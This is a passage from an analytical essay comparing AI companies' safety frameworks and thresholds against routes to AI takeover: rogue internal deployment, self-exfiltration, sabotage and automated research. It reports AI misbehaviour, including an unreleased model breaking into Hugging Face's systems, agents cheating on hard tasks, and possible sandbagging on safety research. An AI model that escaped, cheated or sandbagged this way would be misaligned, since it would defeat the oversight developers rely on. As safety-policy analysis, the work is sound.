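In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, which is separate from the February report but has almost the same text as its sabotage section. METR agreed that the risk was low but wanted deeper analysis, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. It was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, and that misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. The January break-in, which was not discovered until August, gave some support to the concern about undetected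 behaviour.

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, but that doesn't mean it endorsed every step in Anthropic's reasoning. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, but it also used its own evidence, including estimates of the length of tasks Claude models can complete. A reader could therefore accept the conclusion for METR's reasons and still doubt Anthropic's reasoning.

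METR had less information when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but not whether that evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much better access when it reviewed the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but suggests that the models may have crossed an early warning threshold.

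### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concentrates on rogue deployments inside AI companies, an area where Anthropic's February case was thin. METR examined agents in use at Anthropic and three other developers between mid-February and mid-March. It organised the assessment around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment.

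*Means* are the capabilities an agent needs for a rogue deployment. *Motive* is a tendency to act against the developer's wishes, and *opportunity* depends on the agent's access and on how closely people watch it. A rogue deployment requires all three, but only an argument that the agent lacks the means is an inability argument.

URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises some of the evidence, which comes from METR. METR found that AI agents could complete tasks that would take a person more than two days, which is relevant to whether they have the means to take over. It also analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment, and found that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Cheating on a task is very different from wanting power, but it shows that an agent will sometimes break rules to get a result.

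METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment but not make one highly robust. A company can therefore no longer rely on its agents being unable to start one. Their inability to make it highly robust still offers some protection once it has begun, but the company also has to be able to find it and shut it down.

METR's assessment left out indirect ways of undermining human control. These seem to include diffuse sandbagging on safety research, which requires no rogue deployment and very little skill.

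## Which takeover routes do existing frameworks set thresholds for?

A safety framework sets thresholds in advance, unlike a risk report, which describes models that a company already has. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. None of them has a threshold for the gradual transfer of power, and they differ on most of the other routes.

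### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. The first covers models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that help well-funded teams develop new ones. The third covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. Anthropic's February Risk Report has the same four risk categories, which don't include cyber capability or persuasion.

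The misalignment threshold depends on how a system is deployed as well as on its capabilities. A system crosses it if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it is autonomous and deceptive enough to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The same model could cross the threshold at a company that lets it write safety-critical code but not at one that uses it to answer customers' questions.

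For this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects the argument to be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, so it would start as an inability argument. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would add monitoring, limits on access and evidence about what the model is inclined to do.

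However, these arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if its competitors don't. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that models were far enough from the thresholds. It also committed the company to keeping risk acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

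Anthropic now commits to delaying development only when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model or when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Regardless, it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it has crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

### Google

Google sets its thresholds much as one would work out a capability bundle. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, has Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two more for AI research. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. The two Tracked levels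 cover weapons, and stealth and situational awareness, which are the two abilities in DeepMind's scheming case.

When a model reaches a Critical level, Google requires a safety case before general release. For the AI research levels, it also requires one before high-risk internal use, such as having the model build the company's security infrastructure. Development can continue without one. At a Tracked level, Google assesses the remaining risk but does not require a safety case.

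This is a surprisingly light requirement for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when Google can no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control, which is closer to takeover than anything else in the framework. Google reasons that misalignment risk only begins at that level and may become severe once a model can also accelerate AI research. This makes sense for the routes that depend on AI research, but a model could escape or gain influence over officials without being able to do much research.

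Google asks for a safety case only when a model reaches at least one of the levels. It deems the risk from any other model acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harmful scenarios, which is an inability argument. The framework doesn't require anyone to show, for a particular model, that the levels are real prerequisites or that the list of paths leaves out nothing important.

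### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

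OpenAI's framework requires a Safeguards Report, which is similar to a safety case. The report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains. OpenAI suggests that the report could claim, for example, that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, which would be an inability argument.

OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for several of the capabilities most relevant to takeover. It classes long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not formally track. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not meet these criteria. The gradual transfer of power would probably not qualify either, because no test of a model can measure how much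 authority people will give it.

OpenAI fills some of these gaps in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. The framework adds harmful manipulation, without tiers, and loss of control, with three tiers based on autonomy and the ability to deceive. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It does not say which safeguards each tier requires, only that it will not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable.

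### A Critical threshold in practice

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra, an unreleased model that might have reached Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out. It was enough that OpenAI could no longer make the inability argument, even without proof that Astra had the capability.

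OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

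This fell short of the complete halt that the framework prescribes for a Critical model without specified safeguards, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new requirements. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so it may not have broken its own rule. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the update was still being written in mid-August. The threshold did lead to costly action, but OpenAI had to work out much of the response at the time.

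### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta's 2025 framework had thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for misaligned AI. Microsoft's 2025 framework also covered advanced autonomy. xAI's 2025 framework covered loss of control, and one of its measures was how often a model lied in a test. A limit on lying concerns what a model is inclined to do, so meeting it would not support an inability argument.

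### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must analyse how each harm could occur, evaluate the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable by criteria they set in advance.

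They also have to justify that decision in writing. In OpenAI's version, the justification includes reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold, which is close to a safety case that lists its own defeaters. But the Code leaves developers to propose the levels, and OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

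California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds, publish reports on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model evading its developer's control, and a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. They do not include persuasion. The law also covers some risks from models used only inside a company, where a model might get around its oversight.

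New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar requirements from January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires a safety case or sets the thresholds.

The legal definitions cover smaller harms than a company might choose to track. OpenAI counts a risk under its legal framework if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. However, a definition based on a single incident is poorly suited to a gradual transfer of power, which might never involve one.

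### Coverage by route

In the table, "threshold" means the developer has set a capability level that applies directly to the route. "Misuse threshold" means the developer defined the level mainly by what people could do with the model's help. "Indirect" means a broader threshold or a related safeguard would cover part of the route. The entries are approximate because none of the three companies organised its framework around takeover routes.

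| Route | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape and self-sustaining operation | indirect | indirect | exploratory threshold |
| Seizure of digital infrastructure | indirect | misuse threshold | misuse threshold |
| Influence over leaders or the public | indirect | exploratory misuse threshold | indirect |
| Interference with AI research | threshold | threshold (Tracked) | exploratory threshold |
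| Decisive lead through automated research | threshold | threshold | threshold |
| Coercion with weapons | misuse threshold | misuse threshold | misuse threshold |
| Helping a small group seize power | indirect | none | indirect |
| Gradual transfer of power | none | none | none |

Three of Anthropic's "indirect" entries come from its misalignment threshold. That threshold could apply to a system that runs important infrastructure or advises a government, but only if people already rely heavily on the system. A model could become extremely good at hacking without crossing any of the four thresholds, though Anthropic says it deals with some other risks outside this policy.

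The companies also disagree about how strongly to guard against their own staff. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose AI can automate research prevent even malicious insiders, explicitly including the chief executive, from using it to cause a catastrophe. Google thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough against insiders who might misuse its models for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Neither company has a threshold for an AI's ability to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a coup normally requires.

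### Misuse thresholds as evidence about takeover

Google's Critical level for weapons concerns whether a model would help people with low to medium resources do more harm than they could without generative AI. A model below that level is probably unable to guide a novice accomplice through making a weapon. This rules out only part of the weapons route, because the model might still find an expert who needs money rather than technical advice, or gain control of weapons that already exist.

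Crossing a misuse threshold is also weak evidence that a model could take over. A model may be able to help a terrorist with biology but be unable to make long plans or hide what it is doing. The threshold is still useful for assessing misuse risk, because the terrorist can do the planning.

The safeguards these thresholds trigger are often the wrong ones for takeover. To stop misuse, developers filter conversations, verify users, close accounts and train models to refuse dangerous requests. None of this would stop a misaligned model that the company's own engineers were using to work on the company's code. Google requires its misuse safeguards only for external deployment. Protecting model weights from theft is more useful, because it also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company.

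Comparisons with rival models can also be misleading when assessing takeover risk. When Google judges whether a model's misuse risk is acceptable, it considers whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. This makes sense for misuse because a criminal who could use a rival's model gains little from Google's. But releasing a second misaligned model adds another chance of takeover, even if a similar model is already public. Google does not list this comparison among the factors it considers when deploying models that reach its AI research or stealth levels, but it still allows the comparison when deciding how well to protect their weights.

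OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It has to show that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which would be hard to do if the danger is misalignment.

Misuse and misalignment also differ in timing. Someone who wants to misuse a model usually has to wait for its release, so it makes sense to require safeguards just before release. A misaligned model can act while its developer is still testing it. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models could use tools.

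### Have the frameworks caught up with scheming?

*Companies' safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI* made this objection to the first versions of all three frameworks, and to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies had joined. It found essentially the same implicit safety case in each one, in which the developer would test for dangerous capabilities before external deployment and, if the tests found any, would stop users from accessing them. The post called an argument from the absence of dangerous capabilities "straightforward and solid" for the models of the time. But it objected that the companies had no published plan for a scheming model that had such capabilities and used its access to the company's computers to escape.

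The post recommended control arguments for such models. It made a partial exception for Anthropic, which had promised to expand its plan before developing models that posed a risk of escape. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's early ideas for its next safety level might in principle be enough to manage scheming.

All three companies have since changed their frameworks, which partly answers the criticism. Anthropic has a misalignment threshold and assesses each sabotage pathway separately. Google monitors for models that reach its stealth and situational awareness level and considers internal use when it assesses them. OpenAI's 2025 revision requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. A model that reaches High in self-improvement alone triggers only security controls, although such a model could interfere with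 its successors.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version's attention to internal deployment as much better than the earlier version's single sentence on alignment. It still calls the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate, and criticizes OpenAI for not stating how confident it must be that they work. Without a required level of confidence, OpenAI could technically comply with the framework using a weak argument.

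OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face incident and now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, the requirement extends to every use with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

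These are control measures that apply before release, when a scheming model might first have the chance to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also organises safeguards by stage, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

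## How are thresholds for autonomy set?

AI developers use "autonomy" for three abilities of a model: working alone on long tasks, surviving and copying itself outside the developer's control, and automating AI research. A model can have one without the others. A coding agent that finishes a week's work unaided may still be unable to open an account with a cloud provider that checks identities. Until April 2025, OpenAI put all three in one category, "Model Autonomy". It then separated them and set thresholds only for automating research, which it calls AI self-improvement.

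Independent work, self-replication and automating AI research matter on different routes to takeover. Independent work matters on the seven of the eight routes that require planning, because a system that needs a person to correct it every hour could hardly carry out a long secret plan. On the eighth, gradual transfer of power, people can hand over work one short task at a time. Only the escape route strictly requires self-replication. Copies elsewhere would also protect a system that had seized infrastructure or threatened people with weapons, but a system that advises ministers or works for plotters can stay where it is. Only the decisive-lead route requires a system to automate AI research. A system could interfere with research without automating it if people gave it enough of the work to distort the results.

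### What the companies have written down

Anthropic's research threshold covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of the best large research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, because models are probably strongest there, the field is easier to assess, and faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers. A model that was excellent at weapons research but mediocre at AI research could therefore cross the threshold without Anthropic's tests detecting it.

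There are two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" without costing more than five times as much. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI capabilities improve at double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

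An earlier version of the policy described this as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified the wording in version 3.1 because readers could have thought it meant that researchers had become twice as productive.

The two readings differ widely. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would produce two years' gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Suppose AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms, so that they become nine times as efficient in a year, while computing power still triples. The total gain is 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal rate. To reach 81-fold without extra computing power, progress on algorithms would have to be three times as fast as normal.

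OpenAI has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches High when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either early, by "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or late, by a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That pace would have to last for several months, and OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks. OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework, which may change these definitions.

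Google has two Critical levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once Google has used it to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is below both.

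The same model could meet one company's definition without meeting another's. If AI made progress three times as fast, that could meet Anthropic's test for acceleration, Google would have to decide whether threefold was "substantial", and OpenAI's late sign of the Critical level would still be absent. A model that could replace every researcher at four times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

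The companies have written much less about the other two abilities.

| Ability | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone on long tasks | one element of the misalignment threshold | assessed as part of other risks | Research Category |
| Surviving and copying itself | no threshold of its own | no threshold of its own | Research Category |
| Automating AI research | one threshold, which a model can cross in two ways | two Critical levels | High and Critical |

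For long tasks, Anthropic's misalignment threshold refers to a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise one of its High threats, such as a cyberattack. The definition includes tricking people where necessary.

OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication is oddly narrow. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and also to commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, all without using a capability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. A model that spread by breaking into computers would therefore not count, although it might meet OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds.

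### Measuring long tasks

The usual measure of independent work is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

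P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and *k* is 1. It has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour one. Its chance falls to 1% only when a task would take a person almost 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A single success might be enough for a takeover, so an inability argument depends more on the far end of the curve than on the 50% point. Nobody has tests that long, and the curve is a poor guide to performance on such tasks. METR (2026) points out that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit the data at the top and bottom separately. A model that gets better at the tasks it rarely completes can end up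 with a lower 80% horizon.

A 40-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee would often be quicker.

The 50% figure is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which tasks the model always fails, and whether any route to takeover depends on them, would be more useful for a safety case than knowing the average.

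By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test, and METR had few very long tasks and had guessed how long some of them would take a human. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

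METR then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for an update on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from 40 hours to 160, about a working month, in a little over seven months.

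Two recent reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 40 hours could become anything from about 17 to 92. A company that set a threshold in hours could then be more than four months early or late in deciding that a model had crossed it.

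Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

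The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of METR's older tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models most easily on tasks of this kind. A takeover attempt would offer few such checks. For example, deciding whether an official has become suspicious is more like judging an argument than fixing a bug. Weak judgement is therefore a plausible basis for an inability argument, but two kinds of task provide very little evidence for one.

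### Measuring self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, in April 2025. RepliBench divides the ability into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing and running the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. The institute wrote 86 smaller tasks in 20 families, each standing in for a step in the process, instead of letting models spread across the real internet.

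Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models in the original study. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud servers and steal weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

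The results soon improved. In December 2025 the institute reported that two frontier models had succeeded on more than 60% of its self-replication tests, but it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to work.

Dividing the ability into parts helps anyone writing an inability case, because a system has to succeed at all of them. If a model succeeded at each of the four parts 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). With ten complete attempts, though, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, if nobody caught it first. These figures also assume that no human ally helps with the identity checks.

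Evidence on whether models could steal their own weights has also changed since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models try to break through software similar to the first layer of the company's internal defences. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one. This makes it harder to argue that Astra could not get past the first layer, but it does not show that Astra could steal its own weights, because there are further layers behind it.

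Anthropic treats self-exfiltration as one pathway to sabotage, and OpenAI plans to make replication a Tracked Category if it finds that a model can replicate itself. From these policies, a developer can't tell in advance what score on a test like RepliBench would be too high.

### Measuring automated research

OpenAI tests self-improvement with five sets of tasks, which replaced older ones. It retired one earlier test because models were approaching the top score, and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. The five new sets cover:

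- finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments;
- writing fast, low-level code for its hardware;
- training a small language model more quickly;
- improving an existing model with further training;
- competing in machine learning contests.

The debugging test is the most realistic. It uses 41 real bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41), which OpenAI says is still below the level it would treat as a sign of High capability. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay experiments, and because fixing them takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. It therefore expects a model's research ability to show up early in debugging.

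The other tests are less like the work they are meant to represent. In the small-model test, an agent has one graphics processor and must train a small model to a target quality as fast as it can. Its score is the fraction of the original training time it saves, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. Astra scored higher than Sol, but OpenAI notes that this does not show that Astra could design and run the training of a frontier model. A large training run uses expensive computers for a long time, so a mistake costs far more than it would on a single processor.

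OpenAI's own account of its work raises doubts about whether these tests track the High threshold. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reported on 8 September, five days after the system card, that according to the company, AI agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. Taken literally, this means every researcher already had the equivalent of three assistants. The agents' work may be worth less than a good engineer's, since people often give agents jobs they would not have paid anyone to do. Still, if agents do most of the company's work by that measure, OpenAI needs to explain why their impact is smaller than that of one mid-career engineer per researcher.

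*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that outsiders should make that decision. The post points out that for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, OpenAI brought in outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. It also objects that the framework gives no criterion for a "superhuman research-scientist". The Astra system card reports outside tests of biology and cybersecurity, but only OpenAI's own tests of self-improvement. METR's November update provides some independent evidence, but it covers public models, and a company can use a model to speed up its research for months before releasing it.

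#### Asking the staff

Anthropic's February Risk Report relied partly on a survey of employees who used Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed this part of the report in May 2026 and found it inadequate. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because too few people took part, the questions offered too few gradations, and their framing may have affected the answers. METR had also found in its own research that people are poor at giving calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" when it summarised the results.

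METR's more important objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but AI might speed research up enormously before then. If agents did nine-tenths of the work and people did the rest, the model would not have replaced the researchers, yet the company might be doing research several times as fast as its rivals.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This is reasonable evidence about a model that people have used for months, but Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model.

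METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. Task-based tests are unlikely to provide that warning for long. In August, Anthropic said its own tests were saturating, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

#### Measuring the acceleration directly

A company can also look at how much faster its research is going. Google says it may use its own progress as evidence, reasonably, because it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to get AI research out of a model. By contrast, outsiders might try harder than the developer to draw out a dangerous capability such as hacking. Measuring research progress shows only what a model has contributed, so it can miss what the model could contribute. A model that deliberately did mediocre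 research would make the company's progress look slower.

It is hard to estimate acceleration from test results. METR's January note explains that a time horizon has to be combined with records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model, checking its output and doing parts of the work themselves. Collecting these records takes screen recordings or detailed software logs. More work also does not necessarily speed up progress by the same proportion. If OpenAI's agents add three days of good work to each human day, its research labour has quadrupled, but its experiments still have to share the same computers.

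In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at the company by a factor of two, which is the figure in Anthropic's threshold. The estimate alone would not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy also requires a comparison with earlier periods of fast progress and a trend that seems likely to keep accelerating. But it does mean Anthropic can no longer make a simple inability argument about research by pointing out that its models cannot replace its staff. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, and the public version of its next Risk Report leaves out important information, that report must have a full outside review.

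### When each route would open

The tests for self-replication match a takeover route more closely than those for any other ability, because the four parts of RepliBench are the first steps of an escape. Yet no company has a firm threshold for self-replication. A model that completed all four parts would have a copy running elsewhere, but that copy would still have to grow into something that could challenge a government. A threshold at that point would therefore leave some time to respond, though less if the model had human allies.

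The thresholds for automated research fit the decisive-lead route imperfectly. That route doesn't require full automation, since human researchers can supply whatever the system lacks, as METR's objection implies. The thresholds based on speed come earlier, but they detect acceleration only after it has begun. OpenAI's late sign of Critical is an example. If a new generation arrives every four weeks and OpenAI waits three months to be sure that the pace will last, three generations will have passed. OpenAI would then be assessing a much stronger model than the one that first met the definition.

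The point at which a lead becomes decisive would depend on how fast rivals and defenders were moving, so neither a doubling nor a fivefold speed-up marks it. OpenAI justifies its figure by a different danger, that new risks would appear faster than its oversight could find them. Google adds that acceleration will probably come more from models combined with a company's working methods than from models alone. That is somewhat reassuring about theft or escape, because the model would leave those methods behind, but not about a system that stays inside the company.

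A model could interfere with research well before it reaches any of these thresholds. It could distort research without speeding it up, and may need only a few well-placed changes. Anthropic's misalignment threshold suits this route better because it depends on how heavily people rely on a system. Anthropic also warns that by the time AI has automated research, it may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and that assessors should then consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence. An argument that models cannot yet automate research could fail for the same reason if models helped run the tests.

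No takeover route has a fixed time horizon at which it becomes possible, because the horizon a model needs depends on how the plan can be divided. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because many people or many copies of a model could split them up. Similarly, a model with a one-week horizon might manage a plan that would take a person years if the plan could be divided into nearly independent week-long pieces, but a much longer horizon might not be enough if every step depended on the one before. A developer would therefore have to study the plan as well as the model to know what horizon the plan requires.

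Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter safeguards. One candidate is the share of research that AI agents do, which OpenAI already estimates. This share is a weak measure of a model's capability, but it would show when people had begun to depend on AI for the work meant to keep AI safe.

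## How are thresholds for cyber capability set?

In late 2024, a developer could still plausibly argue that its best model was too weak at hacking to do serious damage. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) showed how to set out that argument. Less than two years later, OpenAI concluded that one of its models could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

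### The 2024 template

The template, which Barrett and colleagues later expanded, supports the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument has five parts:

1. *Risk model.* The developer describes a way that harm could happen, consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the model helps a "technical non-expert" to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
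2. *Capability.* The developer states how much help would be too much. Here, the model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
3. *Proxy tasks.* The developer chooses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. Ideally, people at each skill level attempt the challenges too, so that evaluators know what an apprentice would score.
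4. *Test results.* Evaluators test the model as an automated agent, with a person supervising it, or as an assistant to human volunteers. The results have to stay below the apprentice's score.
5. *Defeaters.* The developer records reasons for doubt. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, and a hostile state might have better training data than they do and get more out of the model. Setting the threshold low leaves some room for this kind of error.

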